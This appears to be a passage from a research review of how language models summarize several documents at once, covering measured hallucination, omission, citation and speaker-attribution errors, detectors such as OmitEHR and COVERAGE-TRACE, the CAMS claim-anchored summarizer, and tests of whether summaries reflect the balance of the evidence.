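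These results are weak evidence of how current models perform. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reused the 92 tasks but shortened the haystacks to fit models with smaller input limits, and spread each request over several turns of conversation. Because of these changes, its scores are not comparable with those in the table.

### What models add

The planted claims can also be used to study what models add. Belem and colleagues drew sets of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 documents from the same haystacks, with up to 500 sets of each size for each of the two domains, news and conversations. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B wrote bullet-point summaries of everything the documents contained on one subtopic. Unlike Laban and colleagues, Belem and colleagues did not tell the models how many bullets to write.

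The average false discovery rate ranged from 20% to 45% for news and from 52% to 75% for conversations, depending on the model and the number of documents. The paper describes the rate as nearly constant as the number of documents grew, with changes of about five points for most models and an increase of up to ten points for Gemini 1.5 Flash. However, recall, the share of expected claims that the models reported, fell as the number of documents grew.

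Belem and colleagues then asked only for claims that at least two of the documents shared, which might suit a reader who trusts corroborated claims more. The summaries became shorter, but the false discovery rate rose by about 10 points for news and 4 points for conversations. Most of the errors that people found in these news summaries were claims that appeared in only one document.

In another test, the models had to summarize a subtopic that the documents never mentioned. The subtopic fitted the general theme, and the prompt included an instruction to write "No insights found" if there was nothing to report. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway in 79% of the conversation cases, and GPT-4o did so in up to 44% of cases. Llama 3.1 did best, but even on news it declined only 71% of the time. Models declined less often as the number of documents grew.

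### What the 75% figure counts

The paper's abstract states that "up to 75% of the content in LLM-generated summary is hallucinated". But this figure is the highest average false discovery rate for conversations, so it includes accurate bullets that match no expected claim.

In the bullets that they read themselves, all from summaries of two documents, the researchers found four types of error, which can overlap:

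- Pedantic: the bullet is correct but adds nothing useful. It may restate the subtopic, draw a general lesson or be too vague.
- Instruction inconsistency: the bullet is off-topic or redundant, or it reports a claim from one document when the prompt asked for shared claims.
- Context inconsistency: the bullet distorts the source, for example by turning one person's opinion into a general statement.
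- Fabrication: the bullet contradicts the documents or has no support in them.

The table shows each error type's share of each model's errors in news summaries that could include any claim on the subtopic.

| Model | Errors | Pedantic | Instruction | Context | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31 | 52% | 39% | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 55 | 62% | 53% | 22% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47 | 79% | 23% | 11% | 9% |
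| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 | 60% | 72% | 16% | 4% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 60 | 53% | 87% | 36% | 3% |

These percentages equal about 7 fabrications and 49 distortions among 218 errors, so at most about a quarter of the errors were hallucinations, meaning claims that the sources do not support. If the same mix held for a model with a false discovery rate of 45%, about 12% of its bullets would distort the sources or invent something.

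This breakdown covers news, but the 75% comes from conversations, which had fewer expected claims. Two conversations contained only 2.0 planted claims on the subtopic, compared with 5.2 for two news articles. If each planted claim matches one bullet, a summary with eight bullets has a false discovery rate of at least 75%, even if all eight are accurate.

The paper's appendix supports this explanation. GPT-4o's rate was about 71% for two conversations and 56% for ten, which contained 5.9 planted claims on the subtopic. The paper describes the rate as nearly constant, despite this drop. The rate probably fell because GPT-4o's bullets had more claims to match, since it seems unlikely that the model invents less when it has more to read.

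Bullets on the wrong subtopic account for little of the hallucination rate for conversations. With two conversations, 29% of GPT-4o's bullets matched a planted claim on the right subtopic, and only 36% matched a planted claim on any subtopic. The other 64% could be generic remarks, real but unplanted details of the dialogue, distortions or inventions, and the automatic score does not distinguish between these. The researchers also found that many bullets wrongly scored as hallucinations had merged two ideas into one.

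On the other hand, a stricter count that rejected partial matches would have given even higher rates. The 75% figure is a fair measure of how badly the bullets matched a short list of expected claims, but it is a poor estimate of how much the models made up.

### Newer models

Checking each claim against the sources gives much lower error rates. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,800 conversations, from everyday chats to screenplays and long meetings. The models received one conversation at a time, with a one-line instruction to summarize it. A judge model then split the summaries into facts and checked each fact against the conversation.

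By this measure, the conversations supported 96.4% of the facts in GPT-5's summaries. The figure for GPT-4o was 96.3%, though its false discovery rates on conversations in the earlier study were 56% to 71%. The two studies used different conversations, and Zhou and colleagues did not test sets of several documents, so these numbers do not measure the same task. But much of the gap comes from what counts as an error, since a vague but accurate remark counts against a model in the earlier study and in its favor in the later one.

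GPT-5's coverage was lower, at 81.7%. Zhou and colleagues measured coverage against a list of key facts that Gemini 3 Pro produced and then reviewed. Four of the researchers decided whether to restore the facts that Gemini removed in its review. Each conversation had about 15 key facts, and the average summary contained about 22 facts. At GPT-5's rates, a summary of that length would contain about one unsupported fact and omit about three key facts.

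Two medical studies cited in *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) also found omissions more often than hallucinations. Kahl and colleagues had clinicians review 147 AI-written summaries of patients' charts, and they flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. Williams and colleagues found omissions in 47% of GPT-4's summaries of emergency department visits and hallucinations in 42%.

### What counts as an omission

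Every summary leaves out most of its sources' content, so counting omissions requires a standard for what matters. If a summary of three reports on a depot fire omits the trade union's statement, it is still complete for a reader who only wants the death toll, but a safety inspector may consider that statement the most important sentence in the reports.

The haystack tests use planted claims as their standard, which makes scoring simple because the researchers have a full list of the claims and can trace each one to its documents. The documents are artificial, though. Laban and colleagues point out that they never refer to one another, and Belem and colleagues point out that they contain no contradictions. All the claims on a subtopic have equal weight, whereas a real reader would care more about a death toll than about the time a fire started. For real documents, the standard has to come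 from somewhere else, such as what experts have included in the past or what the user asks for.

### Learning from what experts included

Hospitals have large archives of expert summaries. When a patient goes home, a clinician writes a "brief hospital course", which describes the main events of the stay, using notes from throughout the stay. Lin and colleagues used such summaries, written before language models were in wide use, to build an omission detector called OmitEHR. It works in three steps:

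1. GPT-5-mini compared 2.9 million sentences from the notes of 5,000 admissions with the clinicians' summaries. It labeled each sentence as absent from the summary, indirectly reflected in it or directly stated. About 36% of the sentences were in one of the last two groups, which count as salient.
2. A smaller model learned to predict these labels. It uses the wording of a sentence, its position in the notes, how often it recurs and the rest of the patient's record.
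3. For a new patient, the smaller model ranks all the sentences and keeps the top 100. A judge model checks whether the AI-written summary covers each of these, and the ones it does not cover become candidate omissions.

The judge model checks at most 100 sentences no matter how long the record is, which keeps the cost at $0.03 to $0.13 per summary. Having a language model rate the importance of every sentence costs about six times as much.

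OmitEHR ranked sentences slightly better than the expensive alternative of asking GPT-5-mini to predict which ones a clinician would include. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case (here, a salient sentence) higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. OmitEHR scored 0.828 and GPT-5-mini scored 0.806. These scores depend on GPT-5-mini's labels, which agreed only moderately with those of two clinicians.

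OmitEHR had a clearer lead when two board-certified clinicians judged the top ten candidates from each method without knowing which method produced them. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the summaries for this review, which covered 25 admissions.

| Method | Candidates | Confirmed by at least one clinician | Confirmed by both | Summaries with an omission confirmed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmitEHR | 250 | 141 | 71 | 24 of 25 |
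| GPT-5-mini rates importance | 250 | 83 | 17 | 12 of 25 |

Almost every summary therefore lacked something that both clinicians considered important. These counts may be unreliable because the reviewers had not treated the patients, and they read a language model's short explanation beside each candidate. The candidates included no harmless sentences as a control, so nobody knows how often the reviewers would have confirmed one. The reviewers also disagreed about 70 of OmitEHR's 250 candidates, which shows how hard it is to agree on a standard even within one profession.

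The review does not show how many omissions OmitEHR missed, because clinicians would have to read whole records of about 580 sentences each to find out. On average, the top 100 sentences contained 52% of those labeled salient, partly because an average record has about 220 salient sentences, more than the list can hold. Raising the limit would catch more of them but would also require more checks and produce more candidates to review.

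Past summaries also contain their writers' oversights. If clinicians routinely left out some type of information, a model trained on their choices will rank it low. In other fields, a detector trained on past summaries could learn to ignore minority opinions. The method needs thousands of earlier summaries, which few organizations outside medicine are likely to have.

### Testing for one chosen fact

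In *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026), the user names a single fact that the summary should contain. The detector then changes that fact in the source and measures how much less probable the summary becomes.

Suppose a transcript of a meeting states that nearly three quarters of primary schools were doing well. The detector replaces "three quarters" with "two thirds". If the summary also gives the figure as nearly three quarters, it conflicts with the edited transcript, so a language model will assign it a lower probability than it did with the original. A summary that mentions only "a large share" of schools fits both versions about equally well.

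Write $\ell(S \mid X)$ for the average log-probability per token that a model assigns to the summary $S$ after reading the source $X$, and $X'$ for the edited source. The effect of the edit is

$$\Delta = \ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X').$$

A large $\Delta$ suggests that the summary contains the fact, and a small one suggests an omission. Averaging over up to three replacements, such as "two thirds", "one half" and "one third", makes the result depend less on any one of them. The summary can come from any model or person, but the scoring model's token probabilities must be available.

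The test set had 80 pairs of summaries of meeting transcripts. One summary in each pair contained the chosen fact, and the other was identical except that it omitted the fact or made it vaguer. The detector's AUROC ranged from 0.764 to 0.825 across four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. An entailment classifier, the best of the methods that only compare texts, reached 0.640, although several of the methods tested were adapted from their published versions.

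Karkehabadi and colleagues also tested whether the score depends on the chosen fact. When they applied an edit meant for a different example, AUROC fell to between 0.533 and 0.553, close to chance. Deleting an unrelated passage had no useful effect either. Deleting the fact itself worked about as well as replacing it.

The detector did much worse when tested on whether it responds to meaning or just wording. The researchers rephrased the fact without changing its meaning, measured how much this changed the summary's probability, and subtracted that from the effect of edits that did change the meaning. AUROC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. In one example, changing "simple" to "complex" in the source separated the two summaries correctly, but changing it to "straightforward" also altered their probabilities, enough to reverse their order. Much of the original score may therefore come from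 summaries that repeat the source's exact words, and the detector could wrongly treat a fact as omitted when a summary states it in different words.

This method is harder to apply to a set of documents than to a single transcript. If five documents repeat a fact, changing it in one leaves four that still support the summary, so the detector would probably have to edit all five. The user also has to know which fact to ask about. The safety inspector can use this method to check for the union's complaint only after learning that there was one. OmitEHR can point out facts that nobody thought to look for, but it cannot determine what a particular reader needs.

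### Trading coverage for support

Each claim added to a summary may supply needed content, but it may also be wrong. Dropping every doubtful claim will increase the share of claims that the sources support, but the summary will cover less of the needed content.

In the summaries Belem and colleagues studied, later bullets were less likely to be correct than earlier ones, apart from some vague opening remarks, so they tried keeping only the first five. For GPT-4o's summaries of two news articles, this lowered the false discovery rate by 6.1 points and recall by 4.7. For conversations, it lowered the false discovery rate by 2.2 points and recall by 4.6. A stricter filter deleted news bullets that a language model was not confident were on topic. It lowered the false discovery rate by only 1.9 points and recall by 8.6.

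Setting a fixed length for a summary can also encourage padding when the sources contain little on the topic and force omissions when they contain a lot. When Belem and colleagues set a limit of 300 words, most of the models in an early test tended to fill it, writing up to 200 words more than the expected claims needed. Asking instead for a "concise and clear" summary shortened the results by 50 to 150 words.

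Models that reason before they answer cover more, with slightly lower support. Zhou and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly. Coverage was 71.7% for R1 and 60.1% for V3, while support was 95.7% and 96.2%. Most users would accept that trade-off. A better model can improve on both measures, as GPT-5 does over R1. For a given model, the trade-off is mainly a choice about how much it should write.

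A high support score can hide poor coverage. The table compares two of the six types of conversation in the study:

| Model | Everyday chats: support | Everyday chats: coverage | Meetings: support | Meetings: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.1% | 81.8% | 98.2% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.4% | 75.6% | 97.7% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 90.2% | 79.0% | 96.3% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.8% | 86.4% | 97.0% | 53.9% |

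Summaries of meetings have the highest support scores, but DeepSeek-R1's lacked almost half of the key facts. The models' support scores on meetings are within two points of each other, while their coverage differs by 27 points.

Some of the missing facts may have been reasonable cuts, since the models had no instructions about length or purpose. But an omission can change how a reader understands the claims that remain. For example, Report A fully supports the sentence "The company blames a valve for the depot fire." Without the union's statement that workers had reported the valve twice, a reader may conclude that nobody could have foreseen the fire.

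## Attribution: saying which source supports which claim

A citation lets a reader check a claim without going through the whole source set. For this to work, the citation has to lead to the sources that make the claim, and the sentence has to present the claim as those sources do. The depot fire shows what can go wrong:

| Failure | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist. | "The fire killed 47 people (Report D)." | Look for the source. |
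| The source does not support the claim. | "The ministry puts the death toll at 47 (Report C)." | Read the source. |
| The source supports only part of the claim. | "The company blames a valve that workers, according to a union, had reported twice (Report A)." | Check each part of the sentence. |
| Other sources are missing. | "There was a fire at a depot (Report A)." All three reports say so. | Compare the claim with every document. |
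| The speaker is missing or wrong. | "A faulty valve caused the fire (Report A)." | Check who makes the claim in the source. |

The sentence about the faulty valve contains a speaker error, because it restates one party's allegation as fact. The citation leads to the right report, which contains almost the same words but attributes them to the company. Strictly speaking, the sentence also lacks support, because Report A entails only that the company blames a valve. A checker that looks for similar wording will probably miss the error.

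A missing source does less harm to any single sentence, but it hides how much evidence supports a claim. If a summary cites one report for a fact that three reports confirm, readers cannot tell that the fact has more support than a claim found in only one report. The citation measures of Gao and colleagues don't detect this problem.

### Links to pages that never existed

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured how often models cite web pages that do not exist. They collected about 23,000 different links from ten commercial systems' answers to 100 research questions, and 168,000 links from three models' answers to questions written by experts in 32 fields.

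A program requested every link. If a page did not load, the researchers looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. They counted a dead link as stale if the archive had a copy, meaning that the page once existed, and as hallucinated if it did not.

On the research questions, 5.4% to 18.5% of links were dead and 3.0% to 13.3% were hallucinated, depending on the system. Deep research systems had a combined hallucination rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary web search. That gap comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode, which supplied almost three quarters of the deep research links and hallucinated 13.3% of them, compared with 4.8% for the same model with ordinary search. OpenAI's deep research system had a rate of 3.5%, lower than any of the four OpenAI models with ordinary search. Rao and colleagues suggest that it may cite only pages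 it has opened, though they could not inspect the system to check.

They describe their hallucination rates as lower bounds, partly because they did not count pages that blocked their program. However, the true rates could also be lower than reported, because a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it counts as hallucinated.

On the expert questions, the share of dead links also varied by subject, from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare, where a missing source could do more harm.

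Dead links are the easiest of these failures to fix, because software can test for them. Rao and colleagues gave three models a short program called urlhealth to check their own links and replace bad ones. On 435 of the expert questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. Of 600 such links sampled, 89% were live, or blocked but accessible.

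The model also has to act on urlhealth's results. In an early test, the smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers still did not work. The program also tests only whether a page exists, so it would accept a replacement link that works but does not support the claim.

### Real pages that do not support the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had fourteen models search the web and write reports with citations. A program matched each citation to the sentences it covered, fetched the cited page and recorded whether the link worked. A judge model then decided whether the page was about the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the specific facts.

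The paper calls the last score "factual accuracy", but it is closer to citation precision, because a true claim with the wrong link fails. These are the results for eight of the models:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
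| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open model) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For every model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the cited page supported the claim in 39% to 77% of cases. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim. Newer models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2.

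In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues changed the maximum number of tool calls, such as web searches, that two of the models could make. The table shows the share of citations whose page supported the claim:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

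The average drop from 2 to 150 calls was 42 percentage points, while relevance stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues think that models are more likely to confuse facts from different pages when they have more pages to combine.

The scoring method may explain part of the drop. It tests each citation on its own, so both citations fail if a sentence correctly combines facts from two pages. An agent that reads more pages probably writes more sentences like this. A citation at the end of a passage is also treated as support for all the uncited sentences before it, so the model's own background remarks can lower the score. The judge received at most 5,000 characters of a page when it scored relevance. If the same limit applied to the test for support, facts further down a long page would have counted as missing.

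The samples may be small too. The paper reports 130 research questions, but every model's success rate at producing cited reports is a multiple of 1/30, which suggests that each model answered only 30. The paper also does not give the number of citations behind each percentage in the search-depth experiment. Still, the same scoring applied to both models, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 22 points while GPT-5.4 lost 62. This suggests that more searching need not damage citations as badly as it did for GPT-5.4.

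### Who said it

Human reviewers are better placed to notice a speaker error, especially if they know the source well. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, journalists checked how AI assistants used reporting from the journalists' own organizations. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages.

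In May and June 2025, the journalists put 30 common questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In each prompt, they asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. They then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and added opinions.

Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity, so the average without Gemini would be about 18%. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to verify. For example, it credited an explanation of the Los Angeles fires to CBC News, the Canadian broadcaster, but none of its five links led to CBC. The request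 to use a particular broadcaster's sources may have encouraged such errors, so Gemini's rate could be lower for ordinary questions.

The audit found all the failures in the table above except the missing additional source, which its questions did not test for. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT invented links, some to the broadcasters' own websites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly deleted articles. Perplexity found no report on a Georgian broadcaster's site that Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that "according to" the broadcaster he had not.

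A source can contain every number in a sentence without supporting the sentence's claim. For example, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analyzed in 2024. According to the source, researchers recorded 219 events but had enough information to study only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29.

Speaker errors took several forms:

- Copilot presented the White House's explanation of how it calculated tariffs as fact, although several economists had rejected it.
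- ChatGPT credited President Zelensky with views on a minerals deal that his economy minister had expressed. The source named the right person.
- Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Orbán's critics, when SVT had only reported what critics said.

The last of these errors is easy to make when summarizing news reports, because the publisher's name is on the page and the speaker's name may be several paragraphs above the claim. It is also one of the most damaging errors for a broadcaster with a duty to be impartial.

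In total, 6% of answers had significant problems separating opinion from fact or crediting opinions to the right person. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with the quotes. For instance, Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks.

EBU's press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) puts the rate of misrepresentation at 45%, but that figure is the share of answers with at least one significant problem of any kind, including missing links. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers. The journalists had a stake in the results because they were judging the treatment of their own work. The share of answers with significant sourcing problems ranged from 14% to 51% across broadcasters, and some of that variation may come from different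 standards.

In the BBC's own data, the share of answers with any significant problem had already fallen from 51% to 37% in the six months between two rounds of testing, though the methods differed slightly. In July 2026, the EBU called for stricter accountability for AI companies. Advanced Television's report on this, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), still cited the October 2025 figures, which describe free products from mid-2025.

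### Building a summary from cited claims

Most systems either ask the model to add citations as it writes or search for suitable sources afterwards. Both methods rely on a model to get the link between sentence and source right. Guan instead keeps a record of where each claim came from and builds the summary out of those records. The system, called CAMS (Claim-Anchored Multi-document Summarization), works in six stages:

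1. Extract. A language model lists the claims in each document. For each claim, it writes a version that makes sense alone and copies a verbatim quote that supports it. It does not report the position of the quote, because models often miscount.
2. Locate. Ordinary software searches for the quote in the document and records its position. In tests, 88% of quotes matched exactly and another 9% nearly did. The system discards the remaining 3%, along with their claims.
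3. Cluster. The system groups claims from different documents that entail each other. A cluster keeps the positions of all its quotes, so a claim that three reports make has three passages attached to it. The system also marks clusters that contradict each other, which lets the summary report both sides.
4. Select. A small model scores each cluster for importance and for how well its own quotes support it. Appearing in several documents counts as a sign of importance. The system then picks clusters one at a time.
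5. Rewrite. A language model turns the selected claims into prose. It has to end every sentence with the identifiers of the clusters it used, and software replaces these with the recorded passages.
6. Verify. An entailment model checks each sentence against its passages, first as a whole and then fact by fact. If a sentence fails, the system tries up to twice to repair the citation or the wording, and then deletes the sentence.

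The selection stage has to avoid choosing near-duplicates. If $S$ is the set of clusters chosen so far and $s(g)$ is the small model's score for cluster $g$, the system ranks the remaining clusters by

$$\text{score}(g \mid S) = s(g) - \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{g' \in S} \text{sim}(g, g'),$$

where $\text{sim}$ measures similarity in meaning. A cluster that closely resembles one already in the summary loses up to half a point. Selection stops when the best remaining score falls below 0.6. Raising this threshold gives a shorter summary with better support and lower coverage.

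### What the record guarantees

CAMS cannot cite a source that does not exist, even if all its models perform badly, because software looks up the passages in a stored table and removes any sentence without a valid identifier. Every sentence left in the summary therefore leads to at least one real passage.

It can still cite a passage that does not support the sentence. Guan lists five points where this can happen and tests the stages behind them:

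| Failure point | What goes wrong | Result in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The claim misreads its quote. | 10% of claims, or 6% after the system filters out weakly supported ones |
| Added context | The model fills in the wrong name, time or place to make the claim stand alone. | 12% |
| Location | The software finds the same words in the wrong part of the document. | 4% |
| Clustering | The system merges claims that are not equivalent. | 3% |
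| Verification | The entailment model accepts a sentence that its passages do not support. | People judged 11% of claims in the final summaries less than fully supported. |

The 11% includes errors from any of the earlier stages that the verifier failed to catch.

Speaker errors can pass through all six stages. Suppose Report A reads, "A faulty valve caused the fire, the company said." If the extractor quotes only the first six words, the claim "A faulty valve caused the fire" passes both checks, because the software finds the quote in the right place and the quote entails the claim given to the verifier. A longer quote would prevent this. In Guan's own example, about a drug recall, the quote begins with "the company said", so the record keeps the speaker. A model that summarized the same articles in one step described the impurity in the drug as "linked to" an outside supplier, without mentioning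 that this was the company's version or that government investigators had traced the contamination to the company's own plant.

The human test could not detect speaker errors of this kind because the annotators saw only the claim and the cited passage, without the surrounding text. They would have marked the valve sentence as fully supported.

### Finding all the sources for a claim

The closest competitor to CAMS is Attribute First, then Generate, which Slobodkin and colleagues published in 2024. As Guan describes it, a model first selects passages from the documents, then writes sentences based on them and cites those passages. In both methods, the model chooses the evidence before it writes, but Attribute First works with raw passages. Although it can cite several for one sentence, it does not record when two passages in different documents state the same fact.

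To measure the effect of this difference, Guan used MultiNews, a dataset of related news articles in which people had matched statements in the reference summaries to passages in the sources. Guan gave each system 450 of these statements, each supported by at least two documents, and asked it to find the supporting passages.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMS | 75% | 64% | 69% |
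| CAMS without clustering | 62% | 31% | 41% |
| Attribute First, then Generate | 61% | 38% | 47% |
| Control: always add a second document | 55% | 57% | 56% |

The control tests whether a system could get high recall just by citing more. It adds a passage from the second-best document to every citation, whether or not that passage supports the claim. This raises recall to 57%, but many of the citations are wrong. CAMS finds more of the sources with fewer mistakes, and the advantage disappears without clustering. Since the systems were given correct statements, the 64% measures how well CAMS finds sources. It doesn't show what share of the sources a finished CAMS summary would cite, because errors in extraction and selection would also affect that share.

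Guan evaluated finished summaries separately. Three graduate students judged 255 claims from each system without knowing which system had produced them, and a program recorded how long the students took.

| System | Fully supported claims | Time to check a claim | Cited text per claim | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, citing passages | 68% | 31 seconds | 95 tokens | 1 |
| Attribute First, then Generate | 82% | 14 seconds | 34 tokens | 2.5 |
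| CAMS | 89% | 9 seconds | 22 tokens | 8 |

Citing a short passage instead of a long one accounts for most of the time saved, and Attribute First also does this. The further drop from 14 to 9 seconds may have the same cause, since CAMS cites even less text.

CAMS costs about eight times as much as a single prompt and takes 75 seconds per summary instead of 10. It saves a person 22 seconds per claim checked, so it makes up the extra 65 seconds after three claims. If nobody will check the summary, CAMS still provides better support for the claims but saves no time.

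### Does it help to attribute before writing?

To test whether the order of the steps explains the better citations, Guan built a version of CAMS that used the same claims, clusters, selection and rewriting model but added the citations after the text was finished. Its citation precision was 79%, compared with 84% for the normal version. Guan concludes that the accuracy comes mainly from the claims and the way the system merges them across documents, not from attributing first.

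The order has more effect on whether a sentence gets a citation. When the system searched for sources afterwards, it found no adequate match for 11% of sentences. It also cited fewer passages per claim, 1.3 instead of 1.8, because the search tended to return only the best cluster even when the sentence drew on several.

Adding a verifier helps an ordinary system less than one with stored records, because a bad citation is easier to repair when the system has a list of claims and their sources to choose from. When Guan ran the single-prompt summaries through the verification stage that CAMS uses, citation precision rose only from 59% to 64%, and a coverage score fell from 0.66 to 0.49 because the verifier had to delete many sentences. For a version of CAMS without its own verifier, the same step raised precision from 77% to 84% and lowered coverage only from 0.62 to 0.60.

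These results come from sets of English news articles, with an average of 2.8 articles per set and about 430 words per article. With Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, CAMS still had a citation precision of 79%, compared with 52% for the single prompt, but the share of quotes that the software could find fell from 97% to about 90%. Extraction accounts for most of the cost and grows more expensive with the number of documents, so running CAMS on the hundreds of web pages that a deep research system may read would cost far more than in these tests.

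## Balance: whether the output reflects the weight of the evidence

Suppose eight of ten critics dislike a film and the other two like it. A summary could report that one critic called the film a delight and that another praised its lead actor. Both claims are supported and could be cited correctly, but a reader would conclude that the film was a success. Checking each claim against the sources cannot reveal this error, because the error is in which claims the summary includes.

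To measure balance, researchers have to compare the impression a summary gives with the overall position of its sources. In *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023) formalized this comparison and used it to test the summarization models of the time.

### The summary as a weighted mean

In this model, each document $x_j$ in a set of $n$ has a latent value $z_j$, which the text implies but need not state. For a film review, it is how favorable the review is. The summary should convey the weighted mean

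$$z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j z_j,$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the weight of document $j$ and the weights average 1. If every critic counts equally, and a favorable review has the value 1 and an unfavorable one 0, the film above has $z = 0.2$. The summary that mentions only the two admirers conveys a value close to 1.

The model leads to two tests. The value that the summary conveys should stay the same when the order of the documents changes, and it should shift by as much as the mean does when the mix of documents changes.

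### Results from 2023

DeYoung and colleagues used data from the website Rotten Tomatoes, whose staff write a short statement of the critics' consensus on each film. The films had about 27 reviews each, and the target was the share of positive ones. A small language model trained on film reviews estimated how favorable each summary sounded. The researchers then altered the mix for films with mixed reviews, removing 10%, 20% and so on up to all of the positive reviews, and then doing the same with the negative ones. The table shows the correlation between the summaries' estimated sentiment and the target for some of the systems:

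| Writer | Original reviews | Altered mix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.900 | 0.677 |
| Rotten Tomatoes staff | 0.836 | – |
| QT, which copies representative sentences | 0.788 | 0.796 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.783 | 0.742 |
| PRIMERA | 0.780 | 0.756 |
| AceSum | 0.439 | 0.420 |

GPT-4 scored higher than the human writers, but this does not show that it weighed the reviews better. Its summaries averaged 133 tokens and the human ones 31, and DeYoung and colleagues suspect that the extra length helped. A longer text probably gives the sentiment model more evidence of sentiment. The prompt also named the film, so GPT-4 may have used memorized information about its critical reception. That could explain why its correlation fell so far once the reviews no longer matched the film's real reception, but so could the loss of strongly worded reviews.

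When the share of positive reviews changed, the models' summaries changed too little. They tended to stay clearly positive or clearly negative until the share had changed a lot.

Shuffling the reviews of a film also changed the sentiment of the summary, though less for GPT-4 than for most other models. Two years later, Ma still found a modest order effect in a test with three articles on abortion. An article's place in the order explained 4% to 7% of the variation in how closely Gemini 2.5 Flash's overview matched the article's meaning. Two other measures, word overlap and an entailment score, showed no significant effect.

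The second dataset came from Cochrane, an organization whose reviewers pool the results of clinical trials. Each summary had to convey whether the pooled effect of a treatment was statistically significant. DeYoung and colleagues used a classifier called RobotReviewer to judge this from the text. On the experts' own summaries, its answer matched the pooled result only 68.6% of the time. Always answering "not significant" would have been right about as often, because only about a third of the reviews reported a significant effect.

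GPT-4 got an F1 score of 0.628, averaged over the two answers, and the experts got 0.577. The classifier is weak, so this difference is poor evidence that GPT-4 wrote the more accurate conclusions. GPT-4 may have scored well because it opened with blunt statements about whether the treatment worked, which are easy to classify. When the researchers removed trials so that the pooled result should have flipped, GPT-4's score fell to 0.511.

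### Writing several summaries and choosing one

DeYoung and colleagues' remedy does not change the model. It has three steps:

1. The model writes five candidate summaries. For most models, a penalty on wording that resembles the other candidates keeps the five different.
2. A classifier estimates the value of each source, and a program combines these into the value that the summary should convey.
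3. The program picks the candidate that comes closest. If no candidate is acceptable, it can abstain, which means returning no summary.

For a comedy with 37% positive reviews, the five candidates had estimated values between 0.24 and 0.43, and the program chose one at 0.41. Across all the films, selection raised PRIMERA's correlation from 0.780 to 0.880 and GPT-4's from 0.900 to 0.924. Two of the researchers also compared 100 pairs of PRIMERA's summaries, drawn from the fifth of cases where the two versions differed most. Without knowing which version was which, they preferred the sentiment of the selected one significantly more often.

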